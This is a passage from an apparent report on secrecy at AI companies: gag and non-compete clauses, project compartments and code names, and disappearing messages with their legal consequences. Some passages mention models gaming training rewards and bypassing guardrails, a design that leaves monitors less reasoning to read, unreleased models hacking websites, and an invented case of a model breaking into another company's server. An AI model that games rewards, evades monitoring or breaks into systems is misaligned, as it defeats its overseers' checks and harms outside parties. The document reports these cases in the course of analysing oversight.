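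Anthropic's departing employees could refuse to sign a non-disparagement clause more easily than OpenAI's, because they stood to lose severance pay rather than shares they had already earned. But OpenAI released most of those who had already signed, while Anthropic promised only not to enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. A former Anthropic employee who criticized a military contract or the company's treatment of its contractors would have to guess whether the company considered that a safety concern.

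### The dispute at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's clause became public because of a disagreement about military work. In late April 2026, Google signed a contract that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Breese reported that more than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned the chief executive against the partnership. Liguori resigned on October 20 and gave the BBC an interview, although her contract restricted her from doing so.

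Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report, in which employees said colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare because their contracts prohibited them from publicly criticizing the company. Liguori said that the ban on criticizing Google would in principle last all her life, but that "talking about facts is not criticizing". Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

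Colleagues then looked at their own contracts and found similar clauses. Wilkins reported that dozens joined an internal discussion and that some compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), The Washington Post reported the protest on November 3 after reading one contract and interviewing two current employees. This evidence establishes that the clause exists but gives little indication of how widely Google used it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the number of staff under the lifetime restriction is still undisclosed.

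In a partial concession, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize the company. Google also removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but not from existing ones, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported. A spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility.

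The change to new contracts may be smaller than it sounds. According to Radar Digital, Google removed the part that extended the ban on criticizing the company beyond the end of employment. If so, a researcher who joins DeepMind today still can't publicly criticize Google while she works there. Many employers expect this, and a company can reasonably ask its staff to raise disagreements internally before going to the press. But the ban also keeps the people with the most recent knowledge of a model from publicly criticizing it.

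The three companies used similar promises in quite different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the employee signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance pay, or on joining in some countries | On joining |
| What refusal could cost | Vested equity | The severance payment, or the job | The job |
| Secrecy about the clause | Signers could not mention it | Unclear in some agreements | None reported |
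| What the company did for people who had signed | Released them, except from mutual clauses | Promised not to enforce it against safety concerns | Promised not to enforce it after they leave |
| What it changed for later staff | Removed the clause from standard exit papers | Removed it from standard agreements | Removed the ban on criticism after leaving |

### Whether an unenforced clause does harm

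Google's position implies that a clause nobody enforces is a harmless leftover. Liguori's case gives this some support. She spoke to the BBC, Tech Policy Press and a podcast, and within about two weeks of her resignation Google announced it would not pursue former employees. She told Ette Media in *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that people confuse "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and she encouraged others to speak too. If the real boundaries are that wide, the clause did not stop anyone who was determined to speak.

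Most people are less determined, though, and act on the boundaries they perceive. Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". Suppose an employee puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2 percent and the cost of defending it at £300,000. Her expected cost from criticising the company is only £6,000, but if she were sued she would have to pay the full £300,000, which Google could easily afford and she might not. Any benefit from her warning would go mostly to strangers.

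OpenAI's case also suggests that a threat can work without being enforced. According to Altman, the company never carried out its threat to cancel anyone's vested equity. If most departing employees signed anyway, as the critics thought likely, they did so because of the written threat. They couldn't check whether it had been enforced before, because the agreement was secret.

Promising not to enforce a clause is also weaker than deleting it. The executive who made the promise may leave, and later management may be less lenient toward a critic who is costing the company a large contract. A former employee might persuade a court to hold Google to its assurance, but she would have to pay a lawyer to find out, and she wanted the assurance to avoid that expense. The DeepMind employees asked Google to remove the language from existing contracts because they felt that executives' assurances left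 them uncertain about what they could say. One told the Washington Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

That employee may be too harsh about the motive. Large companies keep old wording partly because amending thousands of contracts in several countries takes work. But Google can give up its own right without renegotiating anything. It could send every current and former employee the same one-page letter, as OpenAI did in 2024. If Google has no plan to use the clause, the letter would cost it very little, and refusing to send one would suggest that someone there still values the clause as a deterrent.

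No one knows how much speech the DeepMind clause has suppressed, because employees also keep quiet when they like their jobs, hope for a reference, hold unvested shares or doubt that speaking would change anything. Liguori mentioned fear of retaliation and career damage, which would remain if the clause were removed.

Companies can justify some non-disparagement clauses. A severance agreement often ends a quarrel, and both sides may want to stop arguing in public. A mutual clause also protects the employee, because it bars her former manager from disparaging her to her next employer. But a company can't easily claim that it needs the clause to stop lies, because defamation law already allows it to sue over damaging false statements. The clause adds the power to restrict true statements and honest opinions, which are what a regulator or a customer would most want to hear about an unsafe model.

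### Paid time away from competitors

Some contracts include a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for competitors until what she knows is out of date. The clause is there because she can't forget a training method, even if she never reveals it.

Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses in the UK for periods of up to a year. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, relaying a Business Insider report, says that the company keeps paying employees' salaries during that time, and that the length depends on the employee's length of service and importance. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google defended the practice as standard, while critics said it stifles talent and may push researchers abroad.

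Continued salary makes this fairer than an unpaid ban or OpenAI's old exit terms, because the company pays for every month of restriction and so has a reason to keep it short. But the salary doesn't make up for everything a researcher loses if she spends 2026 at home. She misses a year in which models changed enormously, and a competitor that wants her in January may have filled the post by December. Nando de Freitas, who used to work at DeepMind, advised people not to sign such contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* points out that this advice is hard to follow for anyone who urgently needs an income.

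A non-compete can prolong the effect of a separate clause that forbids criticism. DeepMind also uses long notice periods, during which a person remains an employee. If Google's assurance covers only people who have left, a researcher who has stopped working but is on twelve months' notice would have to wait a year before she could rely on it. By then the model that worried her might already be on sale. A company could prevent this delay by starting the assurance on the day she stops working.

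### A checklist for judging a clause

An employee reviewing a contract, or a board member whose company is about to issue one, can ask five questions about each restriction. Laws in many countries and US states limit or void some of these terms, but a lawful term can still be a bad one.

1. **What does it cover?** A good confidentiality clause names kinds of information, so that an employee can tell whether a particular fact falls inside it. "Anything that might harm the company's reputation" is a warning sign, and so is a ban on repeating facts that are already public.

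2. **How long does it last?** The duration should match the life of the information, which is short for a launch date and much longer for model weights. It is hard to think of a business reason for a lifelong ban on criticism, since the managers and products that it shields will be gone long before it ends.

3. **What does the employee get for it?** New money for a new promise is a fair exchange if she can refuse it and keep what she has already earned. If the company is offering her own vested shares or final salary, it is giving her nothing. She should also check when she first sees the term, and how many days she has to take advice. Seven days for a decision about $2 million is too few.

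4. **May she tell people that it exists?** A company may want to keep the size of a settlement private. Hiding the restriction itself is much worse, because the public will then mistake a purchased silence for a satisfied one, and other employees can't compare terms.

5. **Does it make an express exception for safety reports?** Contracts often permit disclosures "as required or protected by law", which helps only a reader who knows the law. An employee with a worrying test result on a Friday evening needs to find the answer in the contract.

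A workable exception might read: "Nothing in this or any other agreement with the company prevents you from reporting a risk to safety or security to a public authority, or from giving that authority the information it needs to assess the risk. You do not need the company's permission and do not have to tell the company." The words "any other agreement" matter because an employee may have signed three or four documents, and an exception in one doesn't help her if the equity plan still contains a threat. The exception protects a report to an authority but still lets the company forbid her from posting the training method online. In a non-disparagement clause, the company would also have to let her state honest opinions about safety in public, and it may then decide that the clause is no longer worth keeping.

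OpenAI's exit agreement, as Piper described it, fails the first four questions. The old DeepMind contract fails on duration, and Google's assurance doesn't fix that for people who already signed, because the lifetime ban is still in their contracts.

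## Limiting access with compartments and code names

Companies divide their most sensitive work into compartments so that fewer people know each secret and the company depends less on promises of confidentiality. This prevents employees outside a compartment from leaking the work, but also from noticing when something goes wrong in it.

### How a restricted project runs

Suppose a company with 1,500 employees wants to try a new training method without telling most of them. A manager might set up the project like this:

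1. She lists the people who may know about it. The first list might have 40 names, mostly researchers and the engineers who run the computers, plus a lawyer and two executives.
2. An administrator creates a document folder, a chat channel and a code store that only people on the list can open. Adding a name to the list opens all of them, and removing it closes them again.
3. The manager limits where members may talk about the work. They may use one locked room and the private channel, but not the cafeteria, and they have to check that a colleague is on the list before they mention the project.
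4. The team picks a neutral code name, such as Walnut, for calendars and bookings.
5. The manager makes a rule for admitting others. A member proposes someone and explains why the project needs her, and a named executive decides. If he agrees, a member briefs the newcomer on the work and its rules. Staff call this "reading in", a phrase from intelligence agencies.

The second step also creates a record of who opened which file, which investigators can use to trace a leak.

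The fifth step largely determines whether safety staff get access. The manager writes the first list while thinking about who will build the model. Six months later the project may need a specialist in detecting deception, but she can't ask to join a project she has never heard of. Someone already on the project has to realize she is needed and accept the delay her questions may cause.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

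In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several people close to OpenAI, described a system of this kind at the company called "information tenting", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. While OpenAI was developing the reasoning model code-named Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, so they had to know whether a colleague was cleared before talking about it, McKay wrote in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the separation also covered code and data.

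"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Under a rule like that, a safety researcher who needs one test result must also be given the whole training recipe, so a cautious manager will probably give her neither. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun telling more people about the parts they needed without telling them the rest. That takes more work because somebody has to divide each project into parts that make sense separately.

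OpenAI added physical and network controls at about the same time. Staff had to scan a fingerprint to enter certain areas. The company kept some of its most sensitive technology on computers with no connection to outside networks, and its "deny-by-default" policy blocked internal systems from reaching the internet unless someone had approved the connection. These controls keep out visitors with borrowed badges and remote hackers, but they do little to stop an authorized employee from talking too freely, which is the problem tenting addresses.

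OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder. The Financial Times's sources said the changes sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Tenting would have done little to prevent that, since anyone distilling a model can collect its answers as a customer. It makes more sense as protection for methods that customers can't see.

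The tents may also have been less secure than their rules suggest. Unless OpenAI kept a project's code elsewhere, an engineer outside the tent might have been able to read about the project in the shared code repository that worried staff, even though her colleagues would not discuss it with her. Restricting conversation while leaving documents open causes most of the inconvenience of a compartment but provides little protection.

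Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever helped found after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly applied secrecy measures to the whole firm. Israel Hayom (2025), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks phone and Wi-Fi signals, before entering its offices. This keeps them from using their phones to photograph a whiteboard or record a meeting. The company had about 20 employees at the time and discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Leaving it off makes staff harder to find for recruiters and spies, but also for journalists or officials who want to ask how the company handles risk.

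### What a code name hides

A code name hides what a project is from someone who hears or reads only a fragment about it. A visitor who hears that "the Walnut run finishes on Thursday" learns a name and a date, but not whether Walnut is a new model or an accounting system.

Once someone publishes what a code name such as "Walnut" means, a visitor can look it up online, and a reporter can ask employees about Walnut directly, which gets better answers than asking what the company is working on. People can also make sense of old records, such as a calendar entry for a Walnut meeting two years earlier.

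Code names for OpenAI's reasoning research leaked twice. The first, Q* (pronounced "Q star"), reached the press in November 2023, during the days when the board removed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Hetzner's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023) relayed a report that researchers had alerted the board to a breakthrough on the secret project. When a journalist asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more, which The Decoder took as indirect confirmation that the project was real.

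The code name Q* gave outsiders a technical clue, whatever OpenAI meant by it. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, Q* is the standard symbol for the reward a learner can expect from an action if it makes the best choices afterward. People soon labeled Q* a secret project to build human-level AI.

The project was then renamed Strawberry. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) connected the two names that July, citing a source and an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. The document described what OpenAI wanted the technology to do, including planning ahead and browsing the internet autonomously for research, but not how it worked. The source said that how it worked was a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI. Another source compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method developed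 at Stanford in 2022 in which a model generates some of its own training data. The compartment was partly effective, since the name, the aims and a likely family of methods leaked, but a competitor would still have had to work out the technical details.

Two months later OpenAI released the model as o1, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* (2024). The leak had spoiled some of the surprise, though perhaps not much, since four people told Reuters that the company was already privately telling developers and others to expect a big improvement in reasoning. In January 2026, the notes to Core Memory's podcast interview with Jerry Tworek, who had worked on the project, listed all three names as a joke (*He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, 2026).

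People can read meaning into a code name even when it was chosen at random. Many assumed that OpenAI's code name "Strawberry" alluded to chatbots' notorious miscounting of the letter "r" in that word. "We just chose a random word," Noam Brown of OpenAI said in a post that Willison quotes.

A leaked name can also expose a failure. OpenAI had dropped a project called Arrakis by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than the company had hoped, and the press learned about it that October. Fortune (2023) reported that the result had disappointed some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. OpenAI never sold Arrakis, so customers would probably never have heard of it without the leak.

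The project name Strawberry appeared in OpenAI's own documents, but employees can also invent code words among themselves. If three colleagues call a worrying test result "the weather", neither their manager nor a lawyer who later searches their messages can look the phrase up. The colleagues may be hiding a leak, protecting a complaint from a hostile boss or sharing a joke. Someone who finds a strange word in a leaked message should establish who chose it before drawing conclusions about what the company was hiding.

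### What compartments gain and cost

Companies like short access lists because each added person makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 1,500 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 78 percent. With 40, it is about 4 percent. Real employees aren't equally likely to leak, and a spy will try hard to get onto the list, but the difference is large enough to remain after substantial corrections for these facts. If each project has its own list, a leak also exposes one project instead of ten.

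Limited access can also make a dangerous model easier to manage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access when the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. A company can do this much more easily when a small group uses the model than when half its departments depend on it. But the faults came to light through actual use, which suggests that a very short access list would have left some of them undiscovered.

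Short access lists can hurt safety staff most, because employees who can't find out what their company promised can't notice when it breaks the promise. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even for employees, and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised." This is one anonymous account, and the person may have worked far from the teams that did the checking.

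People inside a project may also misread what they see. Mills reported that as models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards used in training and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating earns a higher score. Cheating can look like progress to 40 people who have spent a year trying to raise that score. A researcher who caught an earlier model using the same trick might recognize it in an afternoon if she had access to the results.

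Duplicated work is more a financial problem than a safety one. If two teams in separate compartments each spend $3 million on the same experiment and it fails both times, the company has spent $6 million to learn one thing. It won't discover the waste unless someone can read both teams' notes.

Compartments do the most harm when two projects are safe separately but dangerous together. One example is the faster design that left monitors with less written reasoning to read. If its team and the team building the monitors don't know about each other, both can report success until the company combines their work. This is a practical worry. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model also means the model will reveal less of its "thinking". The people who build a company's monitors need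 to hear about a change like that while the design can still be altered.

### A warning from Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization had mixed results in the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered it central to security. Most of the more than 100,000 people employed on the project learned what they had been making from the news of the Hiroshima bombing. But compartmentalization did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, from giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs needed the information for his job, so any sensible access list would have included him.

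The rule also nearly caused an accident, which Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, described in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were purifying uranium for the bomb, and few of them knew what it was for. Feynman's colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw them moving uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, which could have set off a burst of deadly radiation. Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and believed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons can sustain one in far less uranium.

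Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to say, if the officers objected, that the laboratory could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the process worked. The officers gave way, and the plant changed its procedures. Feynman was a practiced storyteller recalling events from decades earlier, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But the physics is sound, and the workers could not have made up for the missing fact by being more careful.

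Oak Ridge was lucky that Segrè had a reason to visit and that Oppenheimer had enough authority to make the army listen. An AI company can arrange in advance for such visits and for someone with that authority.

### Judging a compartment

A board member or regulator judging a restricted project can start by asking who outside the project team has both access to the project and the authority to stop it. A long access list is not enough if everyone on it reports to the manager who wants to launch.

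Forty people know about the Walnut project, and none of them is in a good position to say no to it. Two executives on the list can stop the work, but one of them proposed it and the other has promised investors a spring launch. A safety researcher on the team understands the results best and can only advise. The chair of the board's safety committee is independent and could force a delay, but she has seen only one slide that mentions Walnut.

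The company could fix this by admitting the head of safety and giving him the power to block a launch until the board has heard his reasons. He would need the test results themselves, since a summary by the project team would contain only the problems the team has recognized. He would also need permission to give a specialist access when he finds something he doesn't understand. Under the same assumptions as before, admitting him and four specialists would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 3.9 to 4.4 percent.

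That calculation leaves out how useful a reviewer would be to a spy. Spies would most like to recruit someone who can see into every compartment, so five reviewers with full access could be more dangerous than five ordinary members. The company can reduce this risk by letting reviewers read sensitive material only in a secure room and by withholding training details that don't affect safety. OpenAI already accepts a similar arrangement for outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organizations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards under rules that include a secure on-site environment. If a company can admit outsiders on those terms, it will struggle to explain why its own safety staff are too great a risk.

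A restricted project also needs to keep a reviewer on its access list when the company reorganizes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. If a company did divide such work, every restricted project that had admitted the old team would need to name a new reviewer. Otherwise, each successor team could reasonably assume that another had access.

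Code names call for a similar precaution because they can change. A director who had heard a warning about Q* in 2023 could have read a reassuring paper about Strawberry in 2024 without realizing that it concerned the same research. The company can keep a register that the board's safety committee can read, listing every restricted project, its past and present names, and the person outside the team who can stop it. The register needs no technical details. The committee could ask first about any project with no such person listed.

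## Governing encrypted and disappearing messages

A restricted folder does little for secrecy if the people who can open it discuss its contents in a chat app on their own phones. AI companies have good security reasons to want those chats encrypted. Automatic deletion is harder to judge because it may deprive courts, regulators and the company's own safety staff of the record.

### How end-to-end encryption works

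Suppose an engineer uses Signal to tell a colleague that a model has failed a test. In simplified form, this is what happens:

1. Each phone generates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays on the phone. The app gives the public key to the service, which passes it to anyone who wants to write to that person.
2. The engineer's phone combines her private key with her colleague's public key to calculate a secret number. His phone gets the same number from his private key and her public key. The service has only the public keys and can't work out the secret from them in any practical amount of time.
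3. Her phone uses the secret to scramble the message, and the service carries the scrambled text.
4. His phone uses the same secret to restore the message.

Signal changes the encryption key with every message, so someone who steals one key can't read the whole conversation. Slack and ordinary work email protect a message only on its way to a server, which holds a readable copy that the employer can search.

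The company that carries an encrypted message still has to know where to deliver it, and can record when it did. Signal keeps very little of this information. Its published replies to US subpoenas show that it could supply only the dates an account was opened and last connected. An employer that runs the office Wi-Fi may be able to tell that a phone is using Signal, but it can't read the messages.

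Encryption does not protect a message once it is on a screen. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read it, and so can monitoring software that an employer has installed on a work phone. A recipient can also take a screenshot or show the chat to a manager. In March 2025 senior US officials accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a Signal group in which they discussed air strikes on Yemen. The encryption worked, but the editor could read their plans because he was in the group.

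The mathematics behind encryption may also become less dependable. In December 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), about what AI companies had told the US National Security Agency. This is a warning about what models might do, and it doesn't mean that anyone has read Signal messages this way. But a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and try to decrypt them in ten years.

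### What a deletion timer adds

The timer on disappearing messages applies to every phone in the chat. In Signal, the countdown starts for the sender when she sends the message and for the recipient when he reads it. The timer can't erase a screenshot or an encrypted copy that an eavesdropper intercepted and stored.

Encryption and deletion are separate features. An encrypted Signal chat can last for years if its disappearing-message timer is off. Google's internal chats ran on its own system, which the company could search and preserve, but many disappeared after 24 hours.

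Disappearing-message timers improve security, because someone who steals an executive's phone gets a week of conversations instead of three years. But they also make it harder to find out later what people said. If an engineer warns her manager about a failed test in a chat with a seven-day timer, he can deny it the following week, and she will have nothing to show the board.

### Who uses these apps

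The most detailed evidence about an executive concerns Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025, xAI and Musk's social media company, X, sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. In a brief in that case, OpenAI (2026) relied on a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business "almost exclusively" on Signal, that Musk set their messages to delete within a week, and that executives made more sensitive information disappear sooner.

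He now works for OpenAI, which his statement helps. What he saw on his own phone is better evidence than his belief that Musk chose short timers so that no record would survive. In 2022, during Twitter's lawsuit against Musk, a Delaware court found it likely that people whose records Musk had to produce had let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

Executives also hide messages from each other. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever agreed that he had used a form of disappearing email to send OpenAI's independent directors a memo in 2023. He thought the directors should dismiss Sam Altman and worried that the memo would leak. Lawyers still questioned him about the memo in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

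The evidence about ordinary staff is thinner. AIWI, a support group, recommends using Signal on a personal device, and Signal chats figured in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026. Neither fact shows how many employees avoid their employer's systems, or what they mostly discuss when they do.

Researchers at competing companies do organize together. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported on an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed it, some anonymously, although the organizers verified the signatures. The letter said the Pentagon's strategy in negotiating with each company "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Signers who hid their names from their employers probably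 didn't coordinate over work email, but it is an inference that they used encrypted apps.

The same Axios article ends by inviting people who work at AI labs to contact two of its reporters on Signal. The number who have done so is not public.

### When deleting becomes unlawful

US companies can generally delete messages on a routine schedule until they have a legal duty to stop. For federal lawsuits, that duty begins when a company knows, or should know, that the messages may be relevant to a case, which can be months before anyone files it.

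Rule 37(e) of the federal court rules sets out what a judge can do if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve messages and they are lost for good. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as making the party pay costs. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the messages, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party, or decide the whole case against it. In 2020 a California judge imposed that last penalty in a trade secrets case brought by the self-driving car company WeRide. The defendant's chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff they had better use it.

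Employees who sue have the same duty, and whistleblowers can easily overlook it. Christopher Pable, an engineer at the Chicago Transit Authority, and his colleague Haynes tested a weakness in transit software by inserting a fake report of a bridge closure, which appeared on another city's social media feed. According to Kohner, Mann & Kailas' *Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals affirms dismissal of claims*, the two met in a coffee shop before their employer interviewed them, and Haynes decided there to delete a conversation. After losing his job, Pable sued under a federal whistleblower law.

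The court dismissed Pable's case because of the missing messages and his lawyer's conduct, so he never got a trial on whether the Chicago Transit Authority had retaliated against him. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2025 (Illinois State Bar Association, *Pable v. Chicago Transit Authority*, 2025). Yeary, writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, noted that Pable's explanation of the deletion had changed over time, including after he was confronted with a sworn statement from Signal's chief executive. The sanctions listed by the legal commentator Berman total about $150,000, some of it payable by the lawyer. In March 2026, Dreid's *Justices Won't Touch Ex-CTA Worker's Deleted Text Sanction* reported that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

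Courts don't punish every gap in a whistleblower's records. Meta asked a California judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying for a group of states because evidence had been lost. In August 2026 the judge refused, calling the request an obvious "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. An employee who expects a dispute can use encrypted messaging without hurting her case, but she would still be wise to turn off disappearing-message timers and save her records, because deletion can end the case.

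### Google's deleted chats

The leading rulings on disappearing messages at a large technology company concern Google. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store, and other plaintiffs brought similar claims. Google's chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned on a history setting. Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* explains that Google did not suspend this deletion when the lawsuits began and left employees to decide what to keep.

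Google could have preserved the chat history of all of the roughly 360 people under a legal hold, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*. In a filing quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the law "does not call for perfection". It also asked why the chats would contain anything important that was missing from its vast collection of emails, contracts and strategy documents.

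Judge Donato (2023), in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, rejected that defense. He found that employees routinely used the chats for substantive business and that Google did nothing to check whether they were saving the relevant ones (both findings quoted in WRAL TechWire). NBC San Diego reported that he called the practice a "don't ask, don't tell" policy and ordered Google to pay legal fees. At the trial that December, he told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated in a later order that Google had willfully failed to preserve the chats.

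The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) made the same complaint in its case over Google's search business, arguing that Google should have stopped automatically deleting chats in mid-2019, when it could reasonably expect the lawsuit. An employee who turned history on partway through a chat saved only the messages that followed. Legal Dive reported that the government also accused Google of falsely saying it had suspended automatic deletion.

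Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but he declined to punish it over the chats because doing so would not have changed his decision. He said he was not excusing the practice and warned that companies leave preservation to their employees at their own peril. Two federal judges criticized the same habit and only one imposed a penalty, so a company that counts on the milder result is taking a large risk.

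### Regulators and unrecorded messages

In January 2024 the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) changed the standard wording of their document demands. The department's announcement, *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties' Preservation Obligations*, names Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as tools whose messages companies must keep during investigations and lawsuits. An official warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

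The FTC and DOJ described the new wording as a reminder of an existing duty to preserve messages, but companies will find it harder to plead ignorance. The agencies now ask which messaging apps people use and how long the companies keep the data, according to Miller Canfield's *FTC and DOJ Emphasize Companies' Duty to Preserve Ephemeral Messaging*. A company would struggle to answer these questions if it had never asked its staff which apps they use.

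US securities brokers and many other regulated financial firms have a stricter duty to keep business communications, which applies whether or not anyone is suing them. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $200 million because employees had discussed business on personal phones without keeping records. By early 2025 the two main US market regulators had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties on the industry for similar failures. AI companies have no equivalent duty to keep every business message, so these fines don't indicate what an AI company would owe. But many of the fined firms had banned the practice, which shows how widely employees use convenient apps even when a rule forbids it.

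### The FTC's demands on OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands that each ran to more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted records about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations and to question executives. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

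Curi's report does not mention messaging apps. The investigation also concerns consumer protection, while the 2024 notice came from the agencies' competition officials. How the demands apply to Signal is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. A message between two engineers about how a model hacked a website is a record of a security incident, whichever app they used. If they sent it on October 13 with a seven-day timer, it would disappear on October 20, six days after the demand, and their employer would have to prevent that.

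The duty to keep records may have begun before the October demands. According to Curi, unreleased models had already hacked websites, and a government task force co-chaired by the head of the FTC had announced the week before the demands that AI companies must report incidents immediately. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also noted growing public concern about the risks of frontier models. A company that knew of a serious incident and saw regulators taking an interest could hardly claim that the demand was its first reason to keep records.

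### Messages at the Musk trial

Messages that survive can come up in court, as they did in Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* describes testimony about private text messages, emails and the personal journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims.

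Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* quotes a text in which Musk threatened to make Altman and Brockman "the most hated men in America" if OpenAI did not settle, and a diary entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The court also saw two days of texts between Altman and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive after the board removed him in 2023. Digital Today reported that Murati told him in these texts that the board did not want him back.

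The texts with Murati showed the public how a company that builds powerful AI decided who would run it. If everyone had used a seven-day timer, the court would have had to rely on the memories of people with billions of dollars at stake. Many executives will still conclude that they should write less down or set shorter timers.

In the case over Apple's devices, OpenAI complained in May 2026 that Musk's companies had produced ten of his emails, two text exchanges and "none of his Signal or XChat messages" (XChat is X's encrypted messaging service). MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026) quotes the filing. 9to5Mac reported that a judge then upheld an order for the companies to search Musk's SpaceX and Tesla accounts too, because he might be using them for X or xAI business. Apple later settled, but the claims against OpenAI continued, according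 to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

OpenAI faces a similar accusation over customers' conversations. In 2025 a court ordered it to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs for a copyright case, and that June it failed to have the order lifted (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). In July 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that news publishers had since accused the company of deleting conversation logs.

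### A seven-day timer and a legal hold

In this invented example, a team discusses an incident in a Signal group with a seven-day timer, and everyone reads each message immediately.

| Day | What happens | What remains in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An internal model breaks into another company's server. | Everything |
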